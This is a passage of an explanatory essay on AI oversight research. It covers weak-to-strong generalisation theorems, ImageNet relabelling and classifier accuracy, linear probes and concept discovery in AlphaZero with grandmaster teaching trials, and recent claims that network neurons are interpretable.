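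One partial remedy is to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The remedy relies on the student's categories being close to the intended ones. If a student had a strong category that only roughly matched "dog", extra confidence would pull it towards that category rather than the human one.

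### Why disagreement can measure improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relation between disagreement and accuracy. Let $f$ be the function that gives the right answers, $g$ the supervisor's function and $s$ the function the student learns from the supervisor's labels. Let $d(a,b)$ be the average squared difference between two functions' outputs. Then

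$$d(s,f) \le d(g,f) - d(s,g)$$

The last term is the misfit, which measures how much the trained student's predictions differ from the labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$.

The proof assumes that the student picks the function closest to the supervisor's from the set of functions it can learn. This set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set of all linear probes on a frozen representation is convex. The student must also be able to learn $f$ itself, an assumption called realisability.

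If we think of each function as a point, the student's function is the point in the repertoire nearest to the supervisor's. At the nearest point of a convex set, the line to the supervisor's point makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line to any other point in the set, including $f$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from $g$ to $f$ is then at least the sum of the squares of the triangle's other two sides, and rearranging gives the inequality.

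None of the assumptions requires the supervisor and the student to use similar features. The supervisor's function can be anything, and greater disagreement between the two, called misfit, guarantees a greater improvement. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the actual improvement closely matched the misfit. The theorem covers numerical predictions scored by squared error, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the relation to other measures of error. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a measure based on KL divergence. For classification, it also shows that too much training on weak labels can make the student rely on them too heavily.

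Realisability, the assumption that the student can already express the concept, is the one that matters for the worry about human categories. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues relaxes it. If the best function in the repertoire has an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the student's error grows by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1, so the extra term would cancel the guaranteed improvement of 0.05 in the example unless the constant multiplying the square root is small.

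### When disagreement means a missing concept

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for what happens when part of the concept is missing. It applies to a student that fits the labels as closely as a linear function of its representation allows. The supervisor's error $e$ then splits into a part that the student can express and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it can't. The right answer splits in the same way, with $f_{\perp}$ as the part the student can't express. The student's improvement over its supervisor is

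$$\text{gain} = \lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2 - \lVert f_{\perp}\rVert^2$$

The student filters out the mistakes it can't express, but loses whatever part of the concept it can't express.

Suppose functions have three components and the student can represent only the first two.

| | Right answer | Supervisor | Student learns | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
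| Student can express the concept | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 4, 0) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Part of the concept is missing | (4, 3, 3) | (4, 4, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The supervisor makes the same mistakes in both rows, off by 1 on the second component and by 2 on the third. In the top row, the student copies the mistake on the second component but drops the one on the third. In the bottom row, it drops the same mistake but loses a real part of the concept with it, and ends up twice as wrong as its supervisor.

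The misfit is much larger in the bottom row, but how strongly a student disagrees with its labels doesn't by itself show how many mistakes it has corrected. Li and Cai prove that more unlabelled data can't always settle whether a student has improved on its supervisor. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, but different right answers. In one, a student is worse than its supervisor by 1, and in the other it is better by 3. Telling these situations apart requires correct labels. The number needed depends on how much about the right answer remains unresolved, rather than on the size of the student's representation.

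People can supply those labels for categories such as "dog", so they can check whether disagreement is a good sign. Checking is much harder for questions that people can't answer reliably, which are the ones weak-to-strong supervision is meant for. The formula also covers only students whose representation stays fixed, so it doesn't apply when the whole network can be retrained.

### Correct labels nearby

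*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a different explanation of how students correct their supervisors' mistakes. It assumes that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, meaning similar examples, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same label. A student that repeated the supervisor's mistake on one example would then also get many of that example's neighbours wrong, and training penalises this because those neighbours are labelled correctly.

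They call the condition expansion. For two sets of examples, $A$ and $B$, it requires that for every large enough part $U$ of $B$,

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(U)$ contains the neighbours of everything in $U$. In other words, the neighbours of $U$ make up a share of $A$ that is more than $c$ times the share of $B$ that $U$ makes up. Here $A$ and $B$ are the wrongly and correctly labelled examples of one category, and a larger $c$ leaves less room for isolated pockets of mistakes. The supervisor must also be right about more than half of the examples it labels in each category.

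Which examples are neighbours can depend on the student's representation. Suppose the supervisor labels huskies in snow as wolves. If the student represents a husky in snow as similar to huskies on grass, most of its neighbours have the right label and the student will tend to correct the mistake. If the student groups photographs by background, the neighbours are other huskies in snow with the same wrong label, and the mistake remains. The first student needn't recognise huskies as people do. It could group them by some detail of the fur that nobody has noticed.

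Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a crude supervisor for reviews. It labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words, in which case it learns nothing new. A linear probe on SentenceBERT, a network that represents the meaning of sentences, was more accurate than the rules and did reasonably well on reviews that contained neither word. Gröger and colleagues found that more capable models agree more about which items are neighbours, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that those neighbours belong to the same human category.

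A student can also learn to use features that the supervisor can't use at all. Suppose a supervisor labels video clips of birds and recognises the birds only by their appearance. When a wren is both visible and singing, the label is usually right, and the student can learn which song goes with it. The student can then recognise wrens in clips filmed in the dark, where the supervisor can only guess. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) use "overlap density" to mean the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard one, which it can't. They developed a way to estimate which examples contain both, and found that students improved on their supervisors where the overlap was high. With very little overlap, a student may fail to learn the hard pattern and even get worse at the easy one.

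Unfamiliar features are therefore not an obstacle if they often occur together with features people can use. But in the dark, the student labels anything that sings like a wren as a wren, and the supervisor's labels there are too poor to correct it. If another bird imitated the song, the student would mistake it for a wren, which is the same kind of error a probe can make on inputs unlike those people labelled.

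### Different features as protection against noise

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct argument that a student can benefit from using different features from its supervisor. Its example is identifying a car's make from a photograph. The supervisor uses the car's complicated design, while the student uses the simple logo. The supervisor learned from a limited number of noisy labels, so it has picked up some false associations between design and make. Those mistakes are almost unrelated to the logo, so they affect the student like random errors, which average out over many photographs.

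Suppose the features relevant to the task take up $d_s$ dimensions in the student and $d_w$ in the supervisor, with an overlap of $d_{\text{both}}$. The supervisor trained on $n$ noisy labels and then labelled $N$ examples for the student. The student's error from noise is proportional to

$$\frac{d_{\text{both}}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w - d_{\text{both}}}{n}$$

while the supervisor's is proportional to $d_w/n$. The student inherits the noise in the shared dimensions. In the others, it reduces the noise by a factor of $d_s/N$.

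For example, if $d_w = 50$, $d_s = 20$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the supervisor's error is $50/n$. If the supervisor's features include all of the student's, the overlap is 20 and the student's error is $20.6/n$. If their features are less similar, with an overlap of 5, the student's error is $5.9/n$, less than a third as large.

The result assumes that both sets of features can express the task almost perfectly, so it doesn't apply to a student that lacks the concept. It also covers only noise in the labels the supervisor learned from. If everyone who labeled the supervisor's training data had confused the same two makes of car, more labels would not average out the mistake, because the student could learn the combined category from the logos.

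Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how much worse a student performs when it learns from a weaker supervisor's labels instead of correct ones. The gap depends on distinctions that the student's main features can express and the supervisor's can't. If a supervisor can't tell two species of warbler apart, its labels won't separate them, and the student will learn to treat them as the same even if it could have told them apart. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor and still do much worse than it would have with correct labels, as the DINO transformer did. Xue and colleagues turned this into a measure that needs no labels for the task, and it correlated strongly with students' performance in experiments with 150 small networks and 52 language models.

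These results suggest that a useful supervisor can express most of the concept with its own features and makes mistakes that look random relative to the student's features. People seem to meet the first condition easily for everyday categories, but whether they meet the second depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

### Similar mistakes and smaller gains

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students learn more from supervisors that make different mistakes. It measured similarity with an extended version of error consistency, which also counts whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give it. Four small language models supervised three larger ones on 15 tasks. Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors before training (correlation $-0.85$).

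Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. Gain is measured against the student's own earlier accuracy, so a student that starts well behind its supervisor has more room to improve, and it also tends to give different answers from its supervisor. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was $-0.35$. Similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variance in gain, but only about 12% of the variance that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. The remaining correlation is statistically significant but modest. To test whether it is causal, researchers would have to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do.

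They also tried to separate what students already knew from what they learned from the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, students trained on weak labels were right 71.9% of the time, which fits the idea that the labels draw out existing knowledge. When the reverse was true, the weakly trained students were right 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that may be luck, because Burns and colleagues had converted the tasks to questions with two possible answers. Still, if supervisors pass on knowledge, the usual ceiling, which is the accuracy of students trained on correct labels, is too low. On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% with weak labels and 86.3% with correct ones. The researchers estimate that combining all the knowledge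 of both models would give 89.2%.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If that trend continues, AI systems may become less useful for supervising one another, because they will miss the same errors. For human supervisors, a model's similarity to people matters more than its similarity to other models. Most image classifiers make different mistakes from people, and the results for language models suggest that this difference could make human labels more useful for supervising the classifiers.

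### When having the concept is not enough

Even a student that has the concept may not learn to apply it from weak labels. Awano and Suzuki's proof assumes that pretraining provides a subspace containing the target direction, that nearly all training inputs come from that subspace, and that the supervisor's units already point almost exactly in the target direction. The supervisor's errors and the share of inputs from outside the subspace limit how accurate the student's direction can become. So the theory explains how a student can learn efficiently from a good but narrow supervisor, but not how it could learn from a very inaccurate one.

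Awano and Suzuki also proved that ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers can damage concepts similar to the one being taught. Their weak-to-strong procedure preserved those concepts, partly because it trained mainly on inputs relevant to the target. A network could therefore lose a human concept because of how it was fine-tuned, even if it still relied on the same image features.

A model may represent a concept in a form that is hard to use. On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that linear probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. The probes reached 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the correct distinction easier for a probe to detect. They also raised PGR on the chatbot task by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student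 to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels. Both results suggest that researchers can strengthen a poorly represented concept before or during weak supervision.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which the student already has all the concepts it needs but uses them in the wrong proportions. In the paper's setup, a language model infers which of several hidden concepts a question involves and answers accordingly. The supervisor's labels show which concepts the student should use more often, but the supervisor applies each concept imperfectly, and the student doesn't know how the supervisor's answers are distorted.

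They proved that training on such labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. An error also remains if the student first rewrites the labels using its own knowledge. An idealised statistical procedure with access to the same data would find the right answer, so the data contains the necessary information, but the practical methods fail to extract it. In their test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weak supervisors.

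Weak-to-strong supervision has failed on photographs without any obvious change of concept. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used AlexNet, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, as the supervisor to label corrupted ones. The student, DINO ViT-B/8, then learned from those labels. It did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, although the same pair had worked well on clean photographs.

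A picture of a dog still shows a dog after noise is added, so a mismatch in categories is unlikely to be the main cause. The supervisor's labels had probably become so poor, and its mistakes so systematic, that the student learned many of those mistakes and added some of its own. People could cause the same problem when they label unfamiliar material. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different kind of machine.

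Using several supervisors improved the results. The student first learns only from examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each of them. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without being told which one that was. This method outperformed the alternatives on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new periods.

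This works because the supervisors make different mistakes. Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors contain no information about an error they all share, so this method can't reveal one. On difficult pictures, people's mistakes resemble each other more than they resemble most models' mistakes, so even a large panel of people may share many errors.

### From model supervisors to human ones

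Burns, Jeon, Goel and their colleagues all used models in place of people in their experiments. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this substitution by having third-graders, who are about eight or nine, supervise the strongest available models. Chess provides some related evidence. Goel and colleagues mention models that became better players than the people whose games they had learned from. But chess players' errors vary a good deal, and a model can average them out over many players' games.

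The theory suggests that human supervisors have an advantage over AlexNet, because people use different image features from most accurate classifiers, so the student may be unable to predict many of their mistakes. It also suggests a disadvantage, because some human mistakes are systematic, and a student trained on captions or other human writing may be able to predict those. A vision model trained only on unlabelled pictures has had less opportunity to learn how people go wrong, which would make it a safer student in this respect, even if it arranged objects in a less human way.

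People also tend to label the cases they find easy. Burns and colleagues studied this separately by training models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. The training labels contained no mistakes and the models had learned what a good move was, so this limit would remain even with a supervisor who made no mistakes but could judge only easy cases.

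Burns and colleagues' plan explicitly assumes that the concepts people care about, such as honesty, will be natural to future systems. The photograph experiment could test a simple version of this assumption. Researchers could give AlexNet's labels to several frozen students whose representations contain the categories to different degrees, such as networks pretrained on everyday photographs, faces and satellite images. They could compare each student's gain with how well a probe trained on correct labels decodes the categories from the student's representations, and with how closely the student's feature-importance maps match people's. If the theory is right, decodability should predict the gain much better than similarity to people's maps does.

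## What can image recognition tell us about systems far beyond human skill?

The fourth claim in the worry about superhuman AI extrapolates a divergence measured in image classifiers with about human accuracy to systems far more skilful than people. That is reasonable only if outperforming people on ImageNet is at least roughly like outperforming them at chess or scientific research. The comparison fails in one important respect, because people decide what counts as a correct answer on ImageNet.

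### A test that people mark

ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs for which a model's answer matches a human-approved label. A model that sorted animals by a better scheme than ours, with no category close to "dog", would get most photographs of dogs wrong and rank near the bottom, so nobody would call it superhuman. The four EVA models that Linsley and colleagues found to outperform the human panel did so by matching the approved labels more often. To be superhuman on ImageNet, a classifier must keep ImageNet's categories, although it may arrange them unusually or extend them to images no person would include.

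This selection also affects models that learn without labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that virtually every recent paper on vision architectures includes ImageNet results. If a new network made ImageNet's categories hard to recover, its developers would probably change it or never publish it.

A model can even lose points on the test for identifying an image more accurately than the people who labelled it. One ImageNet photograph of a sidewinder was labelled "Saharan horned viper", so a model that gave the right species would have been marked wrong. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two species evolved their similar appearance separately, and they look almost identical to non-experts.

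### How far above people are the best classifiers?

Researchers have relabelled ImageNet's test photographs several times, and the results show that little room is left above human performance. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced a corrected set of labels and found that some models already matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. Models had some influence on these corrections. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), an original label was kept if all six chosen networks agreed with it, and five people reviewed the remaining photographs.

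Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a version of the test that accepts several labels per photograph, in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). The best models scored above 97%, and nearly half of their mistakes turned out not to be mistakes, which leaves roughly 1.5% at most to improve. Yet about 40% of the mistakes were obviously wrong to human reviewers. The researchers put 68 of the worst cases into a separate test, on which models should be nearly perfect but did far worse. A model can therefore match people on average and still make blunders that people would notice at once.

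The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues is the most thorough so far. Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from models, drew a box around each prominent object in all 50,000 test photographs. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, compared with earlier estimates of 11% to 22%. The annotators also had to keep revising the category definitions, for instance to decide whether a toy gun is a gun. None was an expert on wildlife, and all came from Europe, so their labels aren't final either.

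They then tested ten models against both sets of labels, leaving out the photographs with no valid object.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | One category, original label right | One category, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |

The last two columns cover photographs with objects from only one category, scored against the new labels. EVA-02 was the most accurate of the ten models overall but the least accurate on photographs whose labels the annotators had corrected.

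The original labels are wrong for 8.6% of the photographs in this comparison, so a classifier that always named something actually in the picture could match them at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02 matched them 91.3% of the time despite making many real mistakes, so it must have repeated some of the wrong labels. The published figures imply that when the original label was wrong, EVA-02 gave that same wrong label at least 33% of the time, about as often as it gave a correct one (34%).

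Some of this is ordinary confusion, since a picture that misled the original labellers may also mislead a model. But EVA-02 also trained on ImageNet's labels, while the general-purpose models, which relied on those labels less, improved most when the labels were corrected. At the top of the ranking, a higher score on the original labels can mean that a model has become better at predicting the labellers' judgements, as the probe learned to predict the cashier's judgement instead of whether a banknote was genuine.

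Label errors also affect the evidence that models fail in alien ways. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a collection of 10,980 difficult images, and estimated that 36% have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for errors in the audit. Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 433 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, another collection of difficult images, are mislabelled. Choosing images because models get them wrong also selects for images that people labelled wrongly. The commenter who argued with Shah relied on a collection of photographs that classifiers get wrong, and in such collections some of the models' apparent failures are probably correct answers.

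### ImageNet accuracy is not a scale of general ability

Another problem for the extrapolation is that a divergence growing with ImageNet accuracy may be limited to specialised classifiers. On the relabelled test, EVA-02, used only to sort photographs, is about 14 points more accurate than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that reads and writes text and accepts images. GPT-5.4 was also one of the four models whose mistakes on silhouettes were at least as typical of people as people's own mistakes.

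EVA-02's lead depends on having the whole photograph. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each annotated object and showed it on its own, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%. Gemma 4, another general-purpose model, fell from 75% to 60%, which put it slightly ahead. Many of the objects were small, and classifiers trained on full photographs rarely see objects cropped so tightly. Nobody tested people on the same crops, but the result shows that a narrow skill can count as superhuman on ImageNet.

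A broadly superhuman system would differ from these classifiers in ways that could affect its categories. A classifier labels one still picture at a time, and its answer has no effect on the next picture it receives. A system that plans and acts has to represent how things change and what its own actions will do. ImageNet's categories are also fixed in advance, while a system working in the world could form new ones and stop using old ones.

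The most important difference between image classifiers and systems far beyond human skill is what their training rewards. A classifier gets full credit for giving the approved label, so training puts little pressure on it to develop concepts people lack and strong pressure on it to keep the ones they use. Training a system to win games, make scientific discoveries or earn money rewards any concept that helps. Such a system can also surpass people by much more, because a classifier can't score above 100% agreement with its labels, while a chess program can keep getting harder to beat.

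Accurate classifiers may therefore keep human categories either because the categories are useful enough that any capable system would learn them, or only because the test requires them. To tell these explanations apart, we need a system far above human skill that learned without human labels.

### Probing a chess program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero comes close to this. It started with random weights and learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games, labels or advice. Given a position, its network estimates the game's outcome and assigns a probability to each possible move. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. With this search, AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level.

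In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on AlphaZero's network to find out whether it had any of the concepts that chess players use. Many of the concepts they tested came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with human-written formulas for concepts such as mobility, threats and king safety. The researchers added 116 more specific ones, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. A program calculated each concept from the board position, so the labels were plentiful and consistent, which human labels often aren't.

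They took positions from 100,000 human games, recorded the network's 16,384 activations at each layer, and fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to predict the value $c_i$ of a concept in position $i$ from the representation $z_i$:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot z_i+b-c_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1+\lambda|b|$$

The penalty on $w$ pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few activations. The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 other positions and scored it by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. They repeated this at each of 20 layers and at many points over a million training steps, which showed where in the network a concept could be decoded and when in training it appeared.

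Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position combines many concepts, and it was almost impossible to decode from AlphaZero's network early in training. Decoding accuracy started rising substantially after about 16,000 steps and levelled off by about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe at the tenth layer reached an $r^2$ above 0.75. Many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to decode with each successive layer, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's replies before the search begins. A second training run gave very similar results.

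Human concepts appeared in AlphaZero as it became stronger, although nobody had trained it to have them. This is better evidence than any ImageNet score that a capable system can learn human concepts because they are useful.

A few concepts became harder to decode from the later layers of well-trained AlphaZero networks. Probe accuracy for threats, the difference in pieces and Stockfish's measure of material imbalance peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. For material imbalance, the drop appeared only after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues think the network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them or encode them in a way that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who probed only the last layer would conclude that AlphaZero lacked them.

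Some concepts never became decodable, particularly ones about pawns. This may be partly due to the method, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the penalty discourages a probe from using many activations.

In 12 of the probe's largest errors, it rated the position much better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search will find it a moment later, but AlphaZero's network seems to account for it immediately. The probe had learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation, and it failed where that evaluation differed from what the network represented.

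The experiment is a limited test of the worry. Its positions came from human games, so it did not test the probes on the unusual positions that AlphaZero might reach in its own games. Chess players also developed concepts like mobility and king safety because these help win games, and AlphaZero's training rewarded winning. That training would not reward it for learning which games spectators find beautiful. Similarly, an AI's training might do little to reward it for learning some concepts that people care about when supervising it, such as fairness.

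### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Finding human concepts in AlphaZero doesn't show that those concepts explain its superhuman play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the chess study that Hewitt and colleagues cite, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked.

They started from positions on which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which is a large gap at that level. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with worse ones that it rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's representation that captured it:

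$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the representations at step $t$ of the chosen and rejected continuations. In other words, the concept had to be more strongly present throughout the chosen plan, and the description of it had to be as simple as possible. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)

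They tested the general approach on familiar concepts, for which they had labels. The directions it found also worked on new positions. For simple facts about which pieces were on the board, ten examples were often enough to find one. When they pushed the network's representation slightly in the direction of a known strategic idea, AlphaZero solved more puzzles that required that idea. This is evidence that the network uses at least some of the human concepts it represents.

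The search for new concepts produced many candidates, including ones that people already knew and ones that applied to a single position. To narrow them down, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions typical of each concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

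They also required concepts to be more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and extracted two sets of basic directions, $u_i^{\text{human}}$ and $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$, from the representations. A concept's novelty is how much worse the human set reconstructs it:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

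They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At the layer they used most, the representations of AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those of human games spanned 7,857, a difference of only about 5%.

This measure compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, as AlphaZero's network represents them. It doesn't test what grandmasters know, so a concept could pass because players rarely get to use it, even though they know it.

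For a more direct test, the researchers recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper's percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

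| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did by only a single puzzle. No control group studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could have come from easier puzzles in the final round or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The results make it plausible that people can learn such concepts, but don't show how many or how well.

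In one concept that a player seems to have learned, White attacks with a bishop, Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to a square it could have reached directly. This seemingly wasteful manoeuvre leaves Black's king more exposed because the pawn has advanced. In one continuation, that makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for less valuable pieces, even with no immediate way to win. Players already knew the trick of provoking a pawn move, but combining it with a queen sacrifice whose benefits emerge only slowly was unfamiliar. This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first and two of the four new ones later.

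Another concept involved giving up material to gain space and more active pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move in an earlier puzzle but rejected its move in a new one, because Black could hold on to an extra pawn. By AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook defending that pawn would be badly placed.

Schut and colleagues also compared the new concepts with familiar ones. The concept the player failed to learn was positively associated with active rooks and negatively with king safety. Many of AlphaZero's ideas combined recognisable concepts but prioritised them differently from the way people learn to. For instance, AlphaZero put less weight on material and more on space and active pieces.

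Human concepts can therefore persist in a superhuman system without being enough to judge its decisions. Suppose a supervisor uses a probe for king safety to check AlphaZero's moves. In the puzzle with the space advantage, the probe could correctly show that the king is less safe than usual, and the supervisor could wrongly reject the move because no probe detects the combination that compensates for the risk. A move could also look good on every familiar measure and be bad for a reason people haven't learned to recognise.

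In chess, people can settle the question by playing the game out or using a stronger program. Schut and colleagues cite studies that found human concepts in other game-playing networks, including ones for Hex and Go and the network version of Stockfish. Games are convenient partly because their rules define success exactly, but many decisions people want to supervise have no such check.

### Do a network's parts become harder to interpret?

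Probing starts with a concept that people supply, but researchers can also start with a network's own units, or neurons, and ask whether people can describe what each one does. Hubinger attributed to Olah the view that models become easier to interpret until about human level and then begin to use alien concepts. If so, the neurons of stronger models should eventually become harder to describe.

For years, many neurons seemed impossible to describe, even in weak models. One neuron in InceptionV1, the classifier Hubinger used to illustrate the curve, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

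In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He had helped develop the earlier view, but now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

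Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but he attributes this to the network's design. After standard improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. The improvements were meant to help deep networks learn better, so in this case better learning and easier interpretation went together.

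He reports a similar pattern in language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He found similar results in much larger models and says neurons in bigger models tend to be narrower and easier to recognise.

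The improvement over time is harder to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's earlier project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%. With newer tools, Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. Comparing 70% with 90% is fairer, though splitting neurons into positive and negative halves probably makes it easier to find a single meaning. These figures give no sign that interpretability falls as models improve, but they are too rough to establish how fast it rises.

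Researchers also disagree about what counts as a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. With enough effort, a person can often find a phrase that covers a mixed set of examples. Such a phrase can mislead, as with VGG-16's apparent "animal" dimension, which also covered cages. A stricter test is whether the description predicts when a neuron will be active on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests of this kind in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and concluded that neurons can be described concisely and are predictable.

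In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output, whereas most earlier research had looked at what makes the neuron active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel. The mixture looks arbitrary, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

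Researchers have often dealt with polysemantic neurons by training a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to split a network's activity into simpler parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons describe its activity about as sparsely as the autoencoder's parts do. If that holds widely, researchers can study the units the model computes with, and may be less likely to impose their own categories on it.

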